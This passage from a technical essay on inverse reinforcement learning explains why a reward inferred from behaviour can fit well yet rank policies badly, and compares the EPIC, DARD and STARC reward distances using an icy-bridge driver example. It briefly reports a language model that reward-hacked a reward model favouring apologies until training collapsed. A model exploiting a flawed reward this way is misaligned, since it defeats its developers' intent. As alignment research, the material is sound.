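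This happens even if the errors in the inferred values are random and as likely to be too low as too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. Its illustration, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 100 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.5.

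A route planner compares many options, and its estimates are usually least accurate for the roads with the fewest observations. Suppose the estimates for ten familiar roads have a standard error of 0.1 and those for ten unfamiliar roads have a standard error of 1. If all twenty roads are equally good, an unfamiliar road will have the highest estimate more than 99% of the time. Optimisation therefore tends to lead the planner away from the situations where the reward was checked against the driver's behaviour.

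A Bayesian learner with a correct model and prior can allow for this effect by pulling its more uncertain estimates towards the average. This doesn't help in the driver example, because after 10,000 decisions the learner assigns H1 a probability close to 1 and has hardly any uncertainty left to allow for.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives a 2026 case study from the training of language models, where a program called a reward model scores the answers. The reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, so the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.

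### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

A better fit can also give a worse policy when the machine faces the same mix of situations as the driver. Suppose the bridge is far more dangerous than before, so slowing down is worth 500 more than holding speed, rather than 5 more. H1 still makes holding speed worth 1 more than slowing down, and H2 is still exactly right on the bridge. The next table shows how H1's error changes as the true difference grows.

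| True value of slowing down minus holding speed | Probability that the driver slows down | KL of H1 on the bridge (nats) | Visit-weighted KL of H1 (nats) | Regret per decision from optimising H1, 1% bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.0046 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.266 | 0.0127 | 0.05 |
| 50 | almost 1 | 1.313 | 0.0131 | 0.50 |
| 500 | almost 1 | 1.313 | 0.0131 | 5 |

H1 fits better in every row, because its visit-weighted KL is always below H2's, which stays at 0.0261. When the true difference rises from 5 to 500, the average odds in favour of H1 after 1,000 decisions fall only from about 670,000 to 1 to about 420,000 to 1, but the regret from optimising H1 rises from 0.05 to 5 per decision, about 19 times what the driver loses. For H2 to fit as well as H1, the bridge must make up 2.04% of decisions when the difference is 5, and 1.97% when it is 500.

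The KL divergence hardly changes because the driver was already slowing down 99.3% of the time, so that rate could rise by at most 0.7 percentage points. Under H1, slowing down has a probability of 0.269. Even if the driver always slowed down, the KL divergence from H1 would be only ln(1/0.269) = 1.313 nats per crossing, however harmful a skid would be. The machine's loss in value has no such limit, because each extra unit of harm adds a full unit to that loss when the machine holds speed.

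This ceiling depends on how strongly the hypothesis favours the wrong action. If a hypothesis makes holding speed worth x more than slowing down, it can lose at most ln(1 + eˣ) nats per crossing. For x = 10, the limit is about 10 nats, and a loss that large would rule the hypothesis out after very few crossings. For x = 0.1, the limit is only 0.74 nats. But a machine that picks whichever action is worth more under the hypothesis holds speed in both cases, so the slightly mistaken hypothesis leads to the same policy as the wildly mistaken one and is much harder to rule out.

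Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, found a related problem in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where falling off ends the episode with a very large penalty. They recorded 10,000 runs of a simulated agent and inferred the reward with a method that would recover it exactly from unlimited data. The inferred reward showed where the cliff and the goal were, but it "massively underestimates the severity" of a fall. They suggest that the method needed far more data. Saturation would explain why, because an agent that almost always steps away from a cliff behaves nearly the same way whether the penalty for falling is 50 or 500.

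They then let the demonstrator choose how carefully to move. At carefulness level c, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), so each extra level halves the chance of a slip. Each extra level also reduces the reward by the same amount. If we assume for simplicity that every slip leads to a fall, another level is worthwhile only while the harm it prevents exceeds this reduction, so someone who chooses one more level is treating the fall as about twice as bad. With 14 levels, the learner can use behaviour to distinguish penalties that differ by a factor of thousands. The learner recovered the severity of the cliff from 100 runs by an optimal simulated player. It also recovered the severity from ten games played by one of the researchers, though the inferred rewards varied considerably.

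The saturation in the driver example depends partly on recording only a choice between two actions. The learner could infer more about how bad a skid would be from the driver's exact speed or spending on winter tyres. But to do so, it would need a model of how carefulness relates to danger, and that model could be wrong.

### Ninety-nine dull days

The harm from a wrong inference can also come long after the behaviour that led to it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of their actions correctly. A learner that fully understands the goal will predict all of them, but one that makes small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal could fall below 99%.

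The same thing can happen with likelihoods. Suppose the hypothesis "enjoys dull work" gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day. It loses 0.01 nats on each of the 99 dull days and ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats on day 100, for a total of 5.60. A second hypothesis has the right goal but gets some details of the plan wrong, so it gives each day's behaviour a probability of only 0.9. Its total loss is 100 × ln(1/0.9) = 10.54 nats. The odds then favour "enjoys dull work" by about 140 to 1, even though it leaves out the reason for the work. To match it, the second hypothesis would have to give each day's behaviour a probability of about 0.946.

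That kind of accuracy is hard to achieve for long plans, because the value of working today depends on everything the learner assumes about the days between now and the reward. For example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99 per day and the learner assumes 0.95. The learner then undervalues a reward that arrives tomorrow by 4% and one that arrives in 99 days by a factor of about 59. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more generally that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

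A machine that optimises "enjoys dull work" would copy the person for 99 days, do another day of dull work on day 100, and miss the goal. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the learner's predictions will also fail if conditions change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will presumably take it, but the learner will predict that they carry on with the dull work.

In practice, the record may not even include day 100. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet companies have many short snapshots of different people, but much less data that follows one person through a long plan. Even a company that tracks someone for years mostly sees what they do online. Its logs might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the internship that followed. The explanation "enjoys dull work" could then correctly predict everything in the logs.

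Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. A student preparing for an exam reads particular chapters in a particular order, and a learner that models the goal correctly should predict those details better. They find this reasonable, but reply that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models with a better account of the underlying mechanism. Their example is language modelling, where systems that predicted each word from the preceding ones did better than systems built around grammatical trees. This shows that a more realistic model can predict less accurately than a simpler one, but not how often that happens. The details of someone's studying do help if the learner has a hypothesis that uses them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying particular attention to predictions that seem closely tied to the reward.

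### When Alice finally does the work

In their simulation, Alice leaves a tedious task until the last of nine days, and the inferred reward changes as the record of her behaviour grows. Each day, she either works, at a cost of 1, or waits, at no cost. If she works before the deadline, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. The learner knows the cost of working and tries to infer R, which represents how much Alice cares about finishing.

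In the first model, Alice chooses optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. Without noise, she would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. Each day of delay is therefore evidence that R is too small to make working worthwhile, which is why the model gave such a high probability after six days that she didn't care. A machine acting on this inference would help Alice relax and let the deadline pass. If R were actually 10, she would be about 9 worse off.

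On the ninth day, Alice does the task, and the model's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before the first observation. An optimal agent would not have waited, so the model attributes the whole sequence to very random choices. The estimate no longer implies that Alice doesn't care, but the model has learned almost nothing from her finishing the task. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would make the model's mistake worse.

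The second model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overweight the present. To a hyperbolic discounter, working tomorrow always seems much less unpleasant than working today, so they can put off the task every day while still caring about it. On the last day, they can no longer postpone it without losing the reward. This model infers R, the amount of noise and the strength of discounting together, so it can explain the delay without implying that Alice doesn't care.

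The second model works well here because it includes the right explanation for Alice's delay. But Chebolu and Dayan describe procrastination as varied, with possibly diverse causes, and one of the types they simulate involves waiting for more interesting tasks. If Alice were doing that, a learner that considered only noise and discounting would still be misspecified and could misjudge what she wants in a different way.

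### What avoidance reveals

A driver who takes a detour to avoid an icy bridge shows that they dislike it, so a learner that observes the detour can learn something about the bridge without ever seeing the driver on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) recommends also learning from people who are still improving, arguing that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention to avoid danger. That claim is too strong if the demonstrations include the choice to avoid the danger.

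To see how much evidence avoidance can provide, suppose the tunnel was already open when the car made its recordings. The driver prefers it to a careful crossing by 0.5 and so takes it 62% of the time. Under H1, the bridge is better than the tunnel by 0.5, so the predicted share of tunnel trips is 38%. H1 therefore loses about 0.12 nats each time this choice comes up. If such choices made up more than about 10% of the record, with the other decisions in the same proportions as before, H2 would fit the record better than H1. A stronger preference for the tunnel would make this evidence stronger.

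But avoidance constrains only the overall value of going to the bridge. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, identical to H1 except that it subtracts a further 1 from the reward for every crossing, whatever the driver does on the bridge. The table shows the resulting values, with a careful crossing under the true reward set to zero.

| | True reward | H1 | H1 with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
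| Tunnel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bridge, slowing down | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bridge, holding speed | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Best crossing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best action on the bridge | Slow down | Hold speed | Hold speed |

The third hypothesis gives the best crossing its true value of zero, so it predicts the driver's choice between tunnel and bridge exactly. On the bridge, it makes the same mistake as H1 because the extra penalty applies to both actions and cancels out. If the bridge still makes up 1% of decisions, the third hypothesis has a visit-weighted KL of 0.0127 and fits better than H2, however many times the driver chooses the tunnel. We can infer how good the best crossing is from the driver's choice of route, but we can identify that crossing only from decisions on the bridge.

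A machine that optimises this third reward avoids the bridge as the driver does, taking the tunnel whenever it can, and loses nothing while the tunnel is open. But if it ends up on the bridge, perhaps because the tunnel has closed or a passenger lives on the other side, it crosses at full speed and loses 5.

Avoidance is also weak evidence of how bad a place is, because route choices saturate. Suppose the bridge is so dangerous that crossing it at any speed is worth 500 less than taking the tunnel. A hypothesis that puts the difference at 10 fits each choice less than 0.00005 nats worse, since it also implies that the driver almost never crosses. Over 1,000 trips the learner could not tell whether the difference was 10 or 500. If the tunnel closed and the only other route were a long detour worth 50 less than the tunnel, a machine using the figure of 10 would choose the bridge over the detour,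 at a true loss of 450.

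## How can rewards be compared by the policies they favour?

Likelihood ranks H1 above H2, but regret reverses the order. To measure how far each reward is from the true one, we need a distance that is small when two rewards favour the same policies and large when they favour different ones.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose chance alone determines whether the driver's next decision comes at a junction or on the icy bridge. An action then affects only the immediate reward. The true reward is 1 for taking the main road, 0 for taking the side street, 5 for slowing down on the bridge and 0 for holding speed there.

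### Why numerical distance fails

The L2 distance, the most familiar distance between two lists of numbers, is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If we double the true reward, the L2 distance between the original and the doubled version is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. But doubling the reward doubles the value of every policy, so both versions rank all policies in the same order. If we divide the true reward by 100 and compare the result with its negative, the distance is only about 0.1, even though these two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) reject the L2 distance for this reason in *STARC*.

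Constant bonuses cause a similar problem. Adding 100 to both actions on the bridge moves the reward by about 141 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the driver can't influence how often the bridge comes up.

### Regret in both directions

The most direct way to compare two rewards is to find the best policy under one and measure its regret under the other. Suppose half of the decisions are on the bridge. The best policy under H1 takes the main road and holds speed on the ice. Under the true reward, this loses 5 per crossing, or 2.5 per decision on average. The best policy under the true reward slows down on the bridge, which loses 1 per crossing under H1, or 0.5 per decision on average.

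So the answer depends on which reward we start from. The difference is partly due to scale, but if we divide each regret by the gap between the best and worst policies under the same reward, the figures are still 83% and 50%. In the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, no policy has any regret, but a policy that is optimal under that reward can be the worst one under the true reward.

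Researchers often train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out two kinds of error. If training fails, the policy does badly even when the reward is good. The test can also pass a bad reward, because it shows only what the reward ranks first. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option.

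This can also happen when the options stay the same but become riskier. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a three-by-three grid that have the same best route if every move succeeds, so a rollout under those conditions would not reveal the difference between them. One of the rewards includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under the reward with the cliff takes a detour, with a penalty of 1, to stay away from the edge, and the best route under the other reward does not.

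### When two rewards rank all policies alike

A better distance should ignore any difference between rewards that doesn't affect how they rank policies. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies. Neither does potential shaping, which is why some different rewards fit the observed behaviour equally well and still rank policies the same way. Over a whole trip, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

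The remaining change, *redistribution over next states*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose that holding speed on the bridge saves time worth 1 and makes the car skid 10% of the time. One reward function subtracts 60 for each skid, so holding speed is worth 1 − 6 = −5 on average. Another gives −5 whenever the driver holds speed, whether or not the car skids. Both give every policy the same value as long as the chance of a skid stays at 10%.

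### EPIC and what it leaves in

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores scaling and shaping. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random states and actions from distributions that the researcher chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s′, it raises the first term and lowers the average reward for moves that start in s′, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

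If the EPIC distance between two rewards is small, the regret from optimising one instead of the other is limited. The limit is proportional to a number K, which depends on how much more often certain transitions occur under the optimal policies than in the coverage distribution. K is similar to the ratio in Hao and colleagues' condition.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to make their own method fail. In their simulation, an agent has to move around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere, but gives more reward at a distant spot than at the goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured on the transitions of an expert, who almost never goes near that spot, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies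 trained on the true reward. A distance measured only where the demonstrator goes therefore has the same weakness as likelihood.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a policy alongside the reward, was also used to infer two rewards in the same maze. The policies trained alongside these rewards did well, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards' EPIC distances from the true reward, measured over random behaviour, were 0.57 and 0.78, which correctly indicated a problem. Two other learned rewards had distances below 0.07, and policies trained on them did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

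EPIC does not remove redistribution over next states, so it can make opposite rewards look alike. Suppose one reward is one-hundredth of the true reward, the other is its negative, and both also include a lottery for holding speed on the bridge. The lottery gives 10 if the car stays on the road and −90 if it skids. With a 10% chance of a skid, the lottery is worth nothing on average, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the EPIC distance between them is close to zero, because nearly all of the size of both rewards comes from the lottery. The regret bound still holds, because it is also proportional to the size of the numbers in the reward, but it is too loose to be of much use. Skalse and colleagues use a general version of this construction to prove that the EPIC distance can be arbitrarily small for rewards with the largest possible relative regret.

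EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, the first reward gives 1 if a certain action keeps the agent where it is and a tiny positive amount if the action moves it elsewhere. The second reward swaps these two values. The rankings match because both rewards always give a positive amount for taking that action.

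A later distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), makes a similar adjustment but uses the environment's dynamics to choose the next states. This reduces the influence of impossible transitions without eliminating it. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero for every possible move and differ only for impossible ones still have a positive DARD distance. *A general framework for reward function distances*, a workshop paper that preceded STARC, calls both earlier designs ad hoc.

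### Building a STARC distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that are unaffected by all three harmless changes. To calculate one, we canonicalise both rewards, normalise them and measure the distance between the results.

To *canonicalise* a reward is to replace it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues give a method that uses a fixed reference policy, such as choosing actions at random. If V(s) is the value of following that policy from state s under the reward R, the canonical reward is

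c(R)(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)].

The advantage is how much better action a is than what the reference policy would do on average. Redistributing reward across next states doesn't affect it, because the advantage uses only the average over those states. Shaping R doesn't affect it either, because the resulting change in V cancels the shaping term.

To *normalise* the result, we divide it by its size, which removes the effect of scaling. Any norm will do as the measure of size, including the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, we leave it as it is. In symbols, with n for the norm and m for the final measure of distance,

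d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂))).

To canonicalise the driver's rewards, we only have to subtract the average reward in each state, because actions don't affect which situation comes next. The table shows the results in the order main road, side street, slowing down, holding speed.

| | Reward | Canonical reward | Size | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, 0, 5, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 2.5, −2.5 | 3.61 | 0.14, −0.14, 0.69, −0.69 |
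| H1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 |
| H2 | 0.5, 0, 5, 0 | 0.25, −0.25, 2.5, −2.5 | 3.55 | 0.07, −0.07, 0.70, −0.70 |

Half the L2 distance between the normalised lists ranges from 0 to 1, like EPIC. By this measure, H1 is about 0.88 from the true reward, H2 is about 0.05 from it, and H1 and H2 are about 0.90 apart. Ranking by closeness to the true reward therefore puts H2 above H1, the reverse of the ranking by likelihood.

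We can get the same figures from the two differences in value that define each reward, which are (1, 5) for the true reward, (1, −1) for H1 and (0.5, 5) for H2. If we draw these pairs as arrows from the same point, the STARC distance between two rewards depends only on the angle between their arrows. H2's arrow is about 6 degrees from the true reward's, and H1's is about 124 degrees from it. H2 fits worse because of its mistake at the junctions, but that mistake only slightly changes how much the junctions matter relative to the bridge.

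### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues require two properties of a good distance. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under rewards R₁ and R₂. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the return we lose under R₁ by switching from π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The bracket is the difference in return between the best and worst policies under R₁. Soundness therefore guarantees that if the distance is small, no switch that maintains or improves the return under R₂ can lose a large share of that difference. This covers partial improvements under R₂ as well as a switch to its best policy.

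A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some switch approved under R₂ loses at least

L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness rules out false alarms. If two rewards are far apart, there really are two policies on which they disagree badly.

Every STARC distance is both sound and complete. To see why they are sound, suppose two normalised rewards differ by at most ε on any transition. Their discounted totals over a whole trip then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), whatever the policy. If switching policies loses nothing under one reward, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other, which is 200ε if γ is 0.99. To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues look for two policies that tie under one reward but differ as much as possible under the other.

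We can find such a pair for H2. Suppose again that half of the decisions are on the bridge. One policy always takes the main road and slows down on 90% of crossings. Another always takes the side street and slows down on every crossing. Both are worth 2.5 per decision under H2. Under the true reward, the first is worth 2.75 and the second 2.5, so switching from the first to the second loses 0.25, or 8.3% of the range of 3. No switch approved under H2 can lose more. Under H1, the policies that are best and worst under the true reward are tied, so an approved switch can lose the entire range.

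Soundness and completeness largely determine the distance, because any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly uses STARC to measure how far from the true reward a wrong model of behaviour can lead a learner.

But the constants can be far apart, as we see if we return the bridge to 1% of decisions.

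| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| STARC distance from the true reward, unweighted | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Worst approved switch, 50% bridge | 100% of the range | 8.3% |
| Worst approved switch, 1% bridge | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| STARC distance weighted for a 1% bridge | 0.030 | 0.025 |

With a 1% bridge, the worst approved switches have almost the same regret, although the unweighted distances differ by a factor of 18. The last row uses a weighted distance, also from the STARC family, which multiplies the canonical rewards in each state by that state's share of decisions before normalising. It matches the regrets much better, though H2 is still slightly closer. The large gap between 0.88 and 0.05 therefore comes from counting the bridge and the junctions equally. That makes sense if we don't know where the car will drive, but the weighted figures are more informative if we know it will follow the driver's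 usual routes.

The distance also barely reflects absolute stakes. If we raise the advantage of slowing down on the bridge over holding speed from 5 to 500, H1's unweighted distance from the true reward rises only from 0.88 to 0.92. The harm from a full-speed crossing is a hundred times greater, but the range between the best and worst policies has grown too, and the distance concerns the loss as a share of that range. To bound the loss itself, we have to multiply by the range, which requires knowing how bad a skid is.

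### Two rewards with the same best policy

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still be far apart. Suppose one reward has differences of (5, 1), so the choice of road matters five times as much as slowing down on the bridge, and another has (1, 5). The best policy under both is to take the main road and slow down, but the distance between the two rewards is about 0.55, eleven times the distance between H2 and the true reward.

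The rewards (5, 1) and (1, 5) agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. Under (5, 1), taking the main road and holding speed on the ice is better than taking the side street and slowing down, while under (1, 5) it is worse. When half of the decisions are on the bridge, a change of policy that is acceptable under (5, 1) can lose 80% of the range between the best and worst policies under (1, 5).

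This doesn't matter if the car can find and carry out the best policy, because it then behaves perfectly under either reward. But if training stops early, or the car has to give up one goal to achieve the other, the rest of the ranking determines what it does. A passenger with a reward of (1, 5) would then want the car to prioritise being careful on the bridge over choosing the better road.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also judges a learned reward by its whole ranking, comparing how the learned and true rewards rank many different trajectories. The best policies under the learned reward could be tested instead, but they would take too much computation to find in the paper's environments, and the test would cover only the trajectories ranked highest.

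However, we don't need to rank all policies if the machine fully optimises its reward. Two rewards can be far apart simply because they rank bad policies differently. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest that a weaker one could lead to more permissive distances.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, where an action usually led to only a few of the states. Two random rewards are nearly always far apart, so they also moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to create closer pairs. For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward, measured its regret under the other as a share of the range, and averaged the two figures. Averaging makes the regret symmetric, so it can be compared fairly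 with a symmetric distance.

With L2 norms throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The full results show how much each step of STARC contributes.

| | Without normalising | With normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.304 | 0.618 |
| Canonical rewards | 0.146 | 0.856 |

Canonicalising the rewards without normalising them was worse than doing neither. One likely reason is that the researchers multiplied most of the random rewards by different amounts, so the unnormalised distances depended heavily on scale.

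The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice between STARC, DARD and EPIC. STARC reached 0.873 with L1 norms, which add absolute values instead of squares. DARD reached 0.861 with its best combination of norms, slightly above STARC with L2, while one version of EPIC reached only 0.052. STARC's advantage is clearest in its reliability across norms, as its canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations.

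Results in a larger environment were less precise. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, using a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target had an estimated distance of 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would not guess that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate.

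Later work has also found problems with sampling in EPIC. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In a smaller example with eight states, they applied random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times. EPIC's adjusted reward should have been the same every time, and it was when they had data on every transition. With 77% of the transitions missing, its standard deviation was 7.36, although the original reward was only 1.

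Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a different adjustment that handles missing data better. They also consider STARC only marginally better than EPIC and DARD, and computationally demanding, because the method that Skalse and colleagues tested has to estimate a policy's value under each reward. They argue that this largely defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without training. However, the policy is fixed, so the method does not have to search for the best one, and Skalse and colleagues consider it practical wherever reinforcement learning is. For a small problem like the driver's, the computation needed is negligible.

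*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a more serious negative result. It tests methods that use language models to write reward functions for simulated robots. In each round, these methods train a policy on the new reward, then use the results to revise the reward. For four such methods, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward. If closeness helped, smaller distances should have gone with higher scores. But the rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, so closeness had almost no relation to the score. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

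This result is consistent with the regret bound. The researchers measured the distance only on transitions made by a competent policy, so a reward could differ a great deal elsewhere, as Mirage did. Their scores also depend on how easily a training algorithm can learn from each reward, whereas Skalse and colleagues computed the best policies for their small environments. And most of the rewards were fairly close, with average distances of 0.2 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. But the result counts against using EPIC to choose between several reasonable rewards for a robot, at least when the data come only from successful behaviour.

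### Comparing rewards when nobody knows the true one

We had to know the true reward to calculate how far H1 is from it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends such distances for datasets that include the true reward. They are useful for testing a learning method on problems with known answers, but we can't calculate them when we have to infer what the driver wants.

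Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to learn a stand-in for the true reward from a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, any reward within 0.2 of the stand-in must be within 0.3 of the true reward. However, we still need a reason to believe the figure of 0.1. The second is to compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data and look for clusters, since a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. If ten companies recorded ten commuters who rarely cross the bridge, and all chose from the list of H1 and H2, they would probably all settle on H1.

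The distance between two hypotheses can be useful even when the true reward is unknown. H1 and H2 are 0.90 apart, so at least one of them must be 0.45 or more from the true reward. When the two leading hypotheses fit almost equally well but are this far apart, the designer knows that the choice between them could matter a great deal, although the distance can't show which is better.

### Why the answer depends on the environment

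EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, while STARC does. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next, and the rewards depend only on where it is, all policies are equally good, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are. A complete distance therefore has to take the dynamics into account.

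As a result, two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and very different in another. When the chance of a skid is 10%, the reward that subtracts 60 for each skid is equivalent to the one that subtracts 5 whenever the driver holds speed on the bridge, so their STARC distance is 0. If the city grits the bridge and the chance falls to 1%, holding speed is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 under the skid penalty, so the car should no longer slow down. But the flat penalty still subtracts 5 for holding speed. If we ignore the time that a skid takes, the STARC distance rises to about 0.77. EPIC would give the two rewards a positive distance in both cases.

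Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because we can calculate the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the machine will operate. Their method needs only samples from that environment, not a full description of it. But people often infer a reward because they don't know where the machine will have to act. A STARC distance of zero on the icy bridge doesn't guarantee a distance of zero on the gritted one, so a designer would have to repeat the calculation for each set of road conditions the car might meet.

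## How small a modelling error can cause a large error in the reward?

In the driver example, the true reward is missing from the learner's list. Suppose instead that the list includes it, but the learner is slightly wrong about how people choose. The inferred reward might then be slightly wrong or completely wrong.

Hong and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a small error in the model of behaviour causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a tiny error in the model can leave the learner with a very wrong reward. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups make different assumptions about which rewards the learner considers and measure errors in the reward differently.

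### A demonstrator designed to mislead

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the learner's model by giving the model the true reward and calculating the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the policy the model predicts. The strictest version of this measure takes the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards. They first prove a pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Even this largest divergence can be as small as we like while the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half of its largest possible value.

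The proof starts from a record of behaviour and constructs a demonstrator that behaves as the learner's model predicts, except that under the true reward it is far more likely than the model predicts to choose an action very close to one in the record. The recorded actions are then the demonstrator's most likely choices, but the learner takes them as evidence for a different reward. The KL divergence stays small because the affected range of actions is so narrow.

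In the paper's example, a demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward has one parameter, θ, also between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more when θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more when it is near 0. The learner sees a single choice, a number close to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact, θ is close to 0, but the demonstrator is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. If that interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence between the demonstrator's actual behaviour and the model is only about 0.012 nats. Making the interval a thousand times narrower makes the divergence about a thousand times smaller, but the learner still makes the same mistake.

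Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice. The recorded number is the demonstrator's most likely choice but not a typical one, because about 99.94% of the demonstrator's choices fall outside the interval. A longer record would consist mostly of numbers that the model predicts, and the learner would correctly estimate θ to be close to 0. The pessimistic result therefore depends on an unrepresentative record, unlike the driver example, where more data only makes the learner more certain of H1.

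### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues' optimistic result is about the average error over the records that a demonstrator would really produce. It measures the modelling error by the visit-weighted KL between the demonstrator and the learner's model, both with the true reward. It also requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the log-probability of an action against the reward's parameters, the graph must curve downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. Under this condition,

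average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × visit-weighted KL.

Halving the modelling error therefore halves the limit on the squared error. To see why, suppose there is plenty of data, and let K be the visit-weighted KL of the true reward under the learner's model. The best-fitting reward fits at least as well as the true one, and its KL cannot be below zero, so it fits better by at most K nats per decision. If the true reward is at distance e from the best-fitting one, the curvature means it must fit worse by at least (c/2) × e², so (c/2) × e² is at most K. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the learner's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the demonstrator as well.

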